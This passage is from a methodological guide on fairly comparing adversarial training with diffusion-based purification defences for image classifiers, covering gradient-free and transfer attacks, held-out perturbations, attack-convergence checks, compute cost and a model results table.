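At least one attack should also use a different algorithm from the training attack. Carlini and colleagues advise this even when the training attack is thought to be the strongest available, because training may have tuned the model against that particular attack. The advice also applies to purifiers that train on attacks.

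### Step 3: add attacks that both defences face

The shared attacks show when a gradient-based attack is failing. For example, if a gradient-free attack succeeds on more images than a gradient-based attack, the gradient-based attack is faulty.

Dong and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10, under ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255, include three gradient-free attacks with up to 20,000 queries per image. NES and SPSA estimate the gradient by comparing the network's outputs for many slightly different images, while NAttack learns a distribution of changes that are likely to fool the network.

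| Defence | Iterative gradient attack | NES | SPSA | NAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues' network | 48.3 | 65.5 | 61.1 | 48.6 |
| Ensemble trained for diverse predictions | 12.2 | 12.1 | 9.7 | 2.4 |
| Ensemble with random noise inside the network | 23.5 | 79.7 | 78.7 | 48.6 |

For Mądry and colleagues' network, the best gradient-free attack does almost as well as the gradient attack, which is reassuring. For the diverse ensemble, NAttack lowers accuracy by a further 10 points, so the gradient attack was missing adversarial examples. For the random ensemble, the gradient attack succeeds on most images, even though the ensemble looks very robust under NES and SPSA. As with purifiers under Square Attack, the randomness probably keeps query-based searches from finding adversarial examples, so a high score under such attacks is weak evidence of robustness, though a low score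 would still be informative.

Transferred attacks have to come from a suitable source. Dong and colleagues generated attacks on a network trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, and tested them on other networks. Under these attacks, Mądry and colleagues' network kept 70.2% accuracy and an undefended network kept 70.3%, although a direct attack reduces the undefended network's accuracy to zero. That transfer test alone couldn't distinguish a defended network from an undefended one.

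Carlini and colleagues recommend a source that resembles the target as closely as possible, so the source for a purifier should include another purifier. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports attacks built on one diffusion-based purifier and used against others. With a limit of 4/255, its best method succeeded 58.0% to 96.2% of the time, depending on the target, and took 2.3 minutes per image. These results are more relevant to purifiers than those of transfer tests from a bare classifier.

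Both defences should also be tested at larger limits, since a ranking at one limit may not hold at another. Dong and colleagues plot accuracy against ε, and in their white-box tests TRADES scored higher than Mądry and colleagues' network at ε = 0.05 (about 13 levels) but lower at ε = 0.15 (about 38 levels). Results at 8 levels alone would show TRADES ahead but not this reversal.

Such a curve takes little compute with attacks that search for the smallest successful change, because one run per image gives the whole curve. PGD needs a separate run for each limit, or a search for the smallest limit at which it succeeds. At the speed of the attack that Du and colleagues ran on DiffPure, testing 510 images at five limits would take more than six weeks. A reasonable compromise is to run the main test on the full sample and draw the curve from about 50 images, which would take under a day per limit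 at that speed.

### Step 4: hold out some types of change

The main test should include at least one type of change that neither defence was trained or tuned on. The record from the first step shows which types qualify. For example, if one defence was trained on ℓ∞ changes and the other had its noise level tuned on ℓ∞ and ℓ2 changes, neither norm qualifies.

Small rotations and shifts are a good choice because they don't require gradients. Carlini and colleagues point out that an evaluator can try every combination on a grid, so misleading gradients can't protect a defence. Both defences then face the same changes, which is rarely possible with gradient attacks.

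Trying 11 angles and 25 shifts gives 275 versions of each image. At 20 runs per version, a purifier would process 5,500 copies. At the speed Kassis and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10, this would take about 19 minutes per image, similar to a full-gradient attack. An adversarially trained model could complete the same test in seconds. Ordinary training often shifts images at random, though, so the evaluator should check whether either classifier has already learned to handle shifts.

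Other types of change do need gradients, and the evaluator should then compute them through the purifier, as in the main test.

### Step 5: check that the attack works

An attack has converged when more effort no longer changes the result much. Carlini and colleagues suggest checking this by doubling the number of steps and trying several random starting points (ten are usually enough).

Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) show how much this can matter in *Keep It Real*. They tested networks that clean an image by compressing and reconstructing it. One of these, CRDR, has a setting that makes its reconstructions more realistic. The scores below are for CRDR with that setting, tested on 5,000 ImageNet images under PGD with exact gradients.

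| PGD steps | Accuracy at 8/255 | Accuracy at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24.36 | 13.86 |
| 50 | 10.86 | 4.06 |
| 100 | 8.86 | 2.54 |
| 200 | 7.46 | 1.84 |
| 400 | 6.46 | 1.30 |

With ten attack steps, CRDR appears almost four times as robust at 8/255 as it does with 400. The last doubling of the number of steps still lowers the score by one point, which matters if the two defences are two points apart but not if they are 20 points apart.

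A second compression network, Hyperprior, shows why this check isn't enough. Its accuracy was 79.18% under a 400-step attack at 8/255, compared with 79.20% on clean inputs. More steps didn't help the attack because the gradients were useless. When Räber and colleagues replaced them with random numbers, the results were about the same.

Raising the limit to 16/255 exposed the failure, because Hyperprior still scored 77.84% while CRDR was close to zero. Räber and colleagues then trained a separate network to imitate Hyperprior and attacked with that network's gradients, a form of BPDA. Hyperprior's accuracy at 8/255 fell to 0.02%.

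Every defence must fail if the perturbation limit is large enough. At ε = 0.5, an attacker can turn every picture grey, so accuracy on CIFAR-10 can't exceed the 10% that guessing would achieve. If accuracy under an attack stays well above 10% at this limit, the attack has a fault.

An attack can pass this test and still be weak at smaller limits, because poor search directions may be good enough when the limit is large. Räber and colleagues take CRDR's failure at large limits as a sign that its robustness at small ones is genuine. But ten-step PGD reduced accuracy to 13.86% at 16/255 and still overestimated accuracy at 4/255 by 17 points compared with 400-step PGD.

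Carlini and colleagues suggest several other checks:

- Fix the purifier's noise. If the attack still fails, the cause is probably not randomness.
- Try at least 10,000 random changes per image. If they find adversarial examples that the attack missed, the attack needs work.
- Run any new attack on a defence that is already known to be broken.
- Confirm that many small steps do better than one large step.

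Some of this can be automated. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, 2021) proposes six measurements that detect when an attack's search has gone wrong, and a fix for each kind of failure. It reports tests on more than 15 models in three application areas.

Software errors can also weaken an attack. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks and found that implementations of the same attack can give significantly different results. It also found five programming errors. Many implementations return the last altered image instead of the best one, so the evaluator should name the software used and say which image it returns.

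Carlini and colleagues warn against treating their checklist as proof that a defence works. A useless defence could pass every check, and some of the strongest defences known in 2019 didn't satisfy every item.

### Step 6: fix everything else and report the cost

The comparison should use the same test images and scoring rule for both defences, with comparable classifiers and extra data. Otherwise, a difference in score may come from something other than the defence.

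Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *NADD*, illustrate the problem of choosing a baseline. Their purifier adds more noise than earlier ones and corrects the image during denoising to keep it close to the original. It scored 44.23% on ImageNet under AutoAttack with a limit of 4/255, which they call a record for both purification and adversarial training. But in June 2024 the top model on RobustBench scored about 59.6% at the same limit. Their claim may hold for a smaller class of networks, but then they should state that restriction when they make the comparison.

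Inference time belongs next to the score, because adversarial training adds most of its computation once, during training, while a purifier adds computation for every input. Nguyen and colleagues timed three purifiers on ImageNet pictures, using one data-centre graphics card. The last column shows how many of these cards a service would need to process a million pictures a day at that speed.

| Purifier | Denoising steps | Seconds per picture | Cards for a million pictures a day |
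|---|---|---|---|
| NADD | 29 | 1.08 | 13 |
| DiffPure | 100 | 4.13 | 48 |
| Lee and Kim's purifier | 620 | 46.98 | 544 |

Processing several pictures at once could reduce these numbers, but the differences are large enough to affect which defence a user can practically use. Compression is much faster. On another graphics card, Räber and colleagues took half a second to classify 100 pictures, and CRDR added 1.5 seconds. Lee and Kim's purifier took over an hour.

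The evaluator should also publish the code, the model weights and the altered images. In the 2018 study that broke seven of nine defences, re-implementing the defences took five times as long as attacking them, according to Carlini and colleagues.

### Equal attacks or equal effort

One could object that this procedure uses more compute to attack the purifier than to attack the adversarially trained model. Evaluators could instead use the same amount of compute for both attacks.

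Attacks with the same number of steps can require different amounts of computation, because some use one forward and one backward pass per step, while others restart or tune themselves along the way. Cinà and colleagues therefore count every pass through the model and stop each attack when it reaches a fixed total. They designed this method to compare attacks on the same model, and it is fair for that purpose.

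A fixed compute budget works less well for comparing defences. With 1,000 forward and 1,000 backward passes, an attacker could take 1,000 PGD steps against an adversarially trained model, but only 50 against a purifier if each step averages gradients over 20 runs. Each pass through the purifier would also take much longer. The purifier would score higher partly because it is slow and random, even if it had just as many adversarial examples.

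For robust accuracy, it makes more sense to attack each defence until further effort stops lowering its accuracy. Carlini and colleagues argue that few realistic attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000. Effort still matters to someone who expects attackers with limited means, and Dong and colleagues' second curve shows it by plotting accuracy against the number of steps or queries. A defence whose accuracy falls to zero after 100 steps resists that attack better than one that reaches zero after 10, although both end at the same accuracy.

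Stopping an attack too early can make a comparison meaningless. Räber and colleagues reported that CRDR scored 35.88% under ten-step PGD at 4/255. They called its robustness comparable to that of two purifiers, using Lee and Kim's published figures of 38.71% for DiffPure and 42.15% for Lee and Kim's own purifier. But when Räber and colleagues ran a 400-step test, CRDR scored 19.22%. The purifiers' figures also came from a short attack, so these numbers don't show which of the three is most robust.

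Cinà and colleagues also propose a measure of how close an attack comes to the best one available. It uses the area under the curve of accuracy against ε:

$$\xi=\frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0-S}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0-S^{*}}$$

Here $\rho$ is clean accuracy, $S$ is the area for the attack, and $S^{*}$ is the area when each image counts as broken at the smallest change that any tested attack found. Both areas are measured over limits from zero to $\varepsilon_0$, where the combined attacks break every image. The score ranges from 0 for an attack that never succeeds to 1 for one that always finds the smallest known change. If clean accuracy is 90% and $\varepsilon_0$ is 16 levels, then $\rho\,\varepsilon_0$ is 14.4. If the attack's area is 7 and the combined attacks' area is 5, the attack scores 0.79.

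The measure is only as good as the attacks in the pool. If every attack on a purifier used BPDA, the best of them could score close to 1 and still miss most of the adversarial examples.

### Choosing and weighting the held-out attacks

The choice of held-out attacks can favour either side. A purifier's designers might choose changes that look like noise, while supporters of adversarial training might choose smooth shifts in colour. It would be better if someone outside both teams chose the attacks after both defences were finished. If that isn't possible, the evaluator can commit to a list before testing and publish every result.

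Using a public list of attacks prevents anyone from tailoring the suite to one comparison, but it also lets designers tailor their defences to the list. The ImageNet-UA suite has been public since 2019, so any recent designer could have studied it. Kang, Sun and colleagues introduced four new attacks for the suite that year in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, and found that the defences of the time gave little protection against unforeseen attacks.

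A designer who tries ten versions of a defence and publishes the one with the best held-out score has used the suite for tuning without training on it. Even if all ten were equally good, the best score would probably be about three points too high by luck, assuming each version was tested on a separate sample of 512 images. The evaluator should record when the suite came out and whether the designers had tested on it before. New or secret attacks are safer, but others can't check results on secret attacks until someone publishes the attacks.

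There is also no agreed way to weight the threats. In the ten-image example, suppose that a share $w$ of attackers stay within the declared threat model and the rest use C. The trained model then has the higher expected accuracy if

$$60w+20(1-w) \;>\; 40w+50(1-w)$$

which means that $w$ must exceed 60%. Evaluators rarely know the true share, and attackers may change their methods once they learn which defence is in use. It's more useful to report the scores separately and state the break-even share, so that readers can apply their own estimate. If attackers can choose freely, the worst case over all the attacks matters more than any weighting.

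### A model results table

Li and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10 provides many of the entries a full table needs. The trained column gives the accuracy of the best adversarially trained network in their tests. Accuracies are in per cent, and a dash marks an entry missing from their comparison.

| What to report | Adversarially trained network | DiffPure with five denoising steps |
|---|---|---|
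| Used in development | ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255 and synthetic images | Clean images; noise level chosen under attack |
| Number of test images | – | 512 |
| Clean accuracy | 93.25 | 92.5 |
| ℓ∞ at 8/255, strongest attack | 70.72 (AutoAttack) | 42.2 (full-gradient PGD) |
| ℓ∞ at 8/255, Square Attack | 76.30 | 90.2 to 90.9 |
| ℓ∞ at 8/255, transferred attack | 90.34 | 90.2 to 90.9 |
| ℓ∞ at 8/255, worst case per image | At most 70.72 | At most 42.2 |
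| ℓ1 at 12 | 8.48 | 44.3 |
| ℓ2 at 1 | 28.98 | 60.8 |
| Rotations and shifts | – | – |
| ℓ∞ at 16/255 and 0.5 | – | – |
| Change after doubling the attack steps | – | No fall, for the version with 100 random steps |
| Attack effort per image | AutoAttack's fixed settings | 200 steps × 20 runs × 5 denoising steps |
| Work to classify one image | One classifier run | Five diffusion-network runs and one classifier run |
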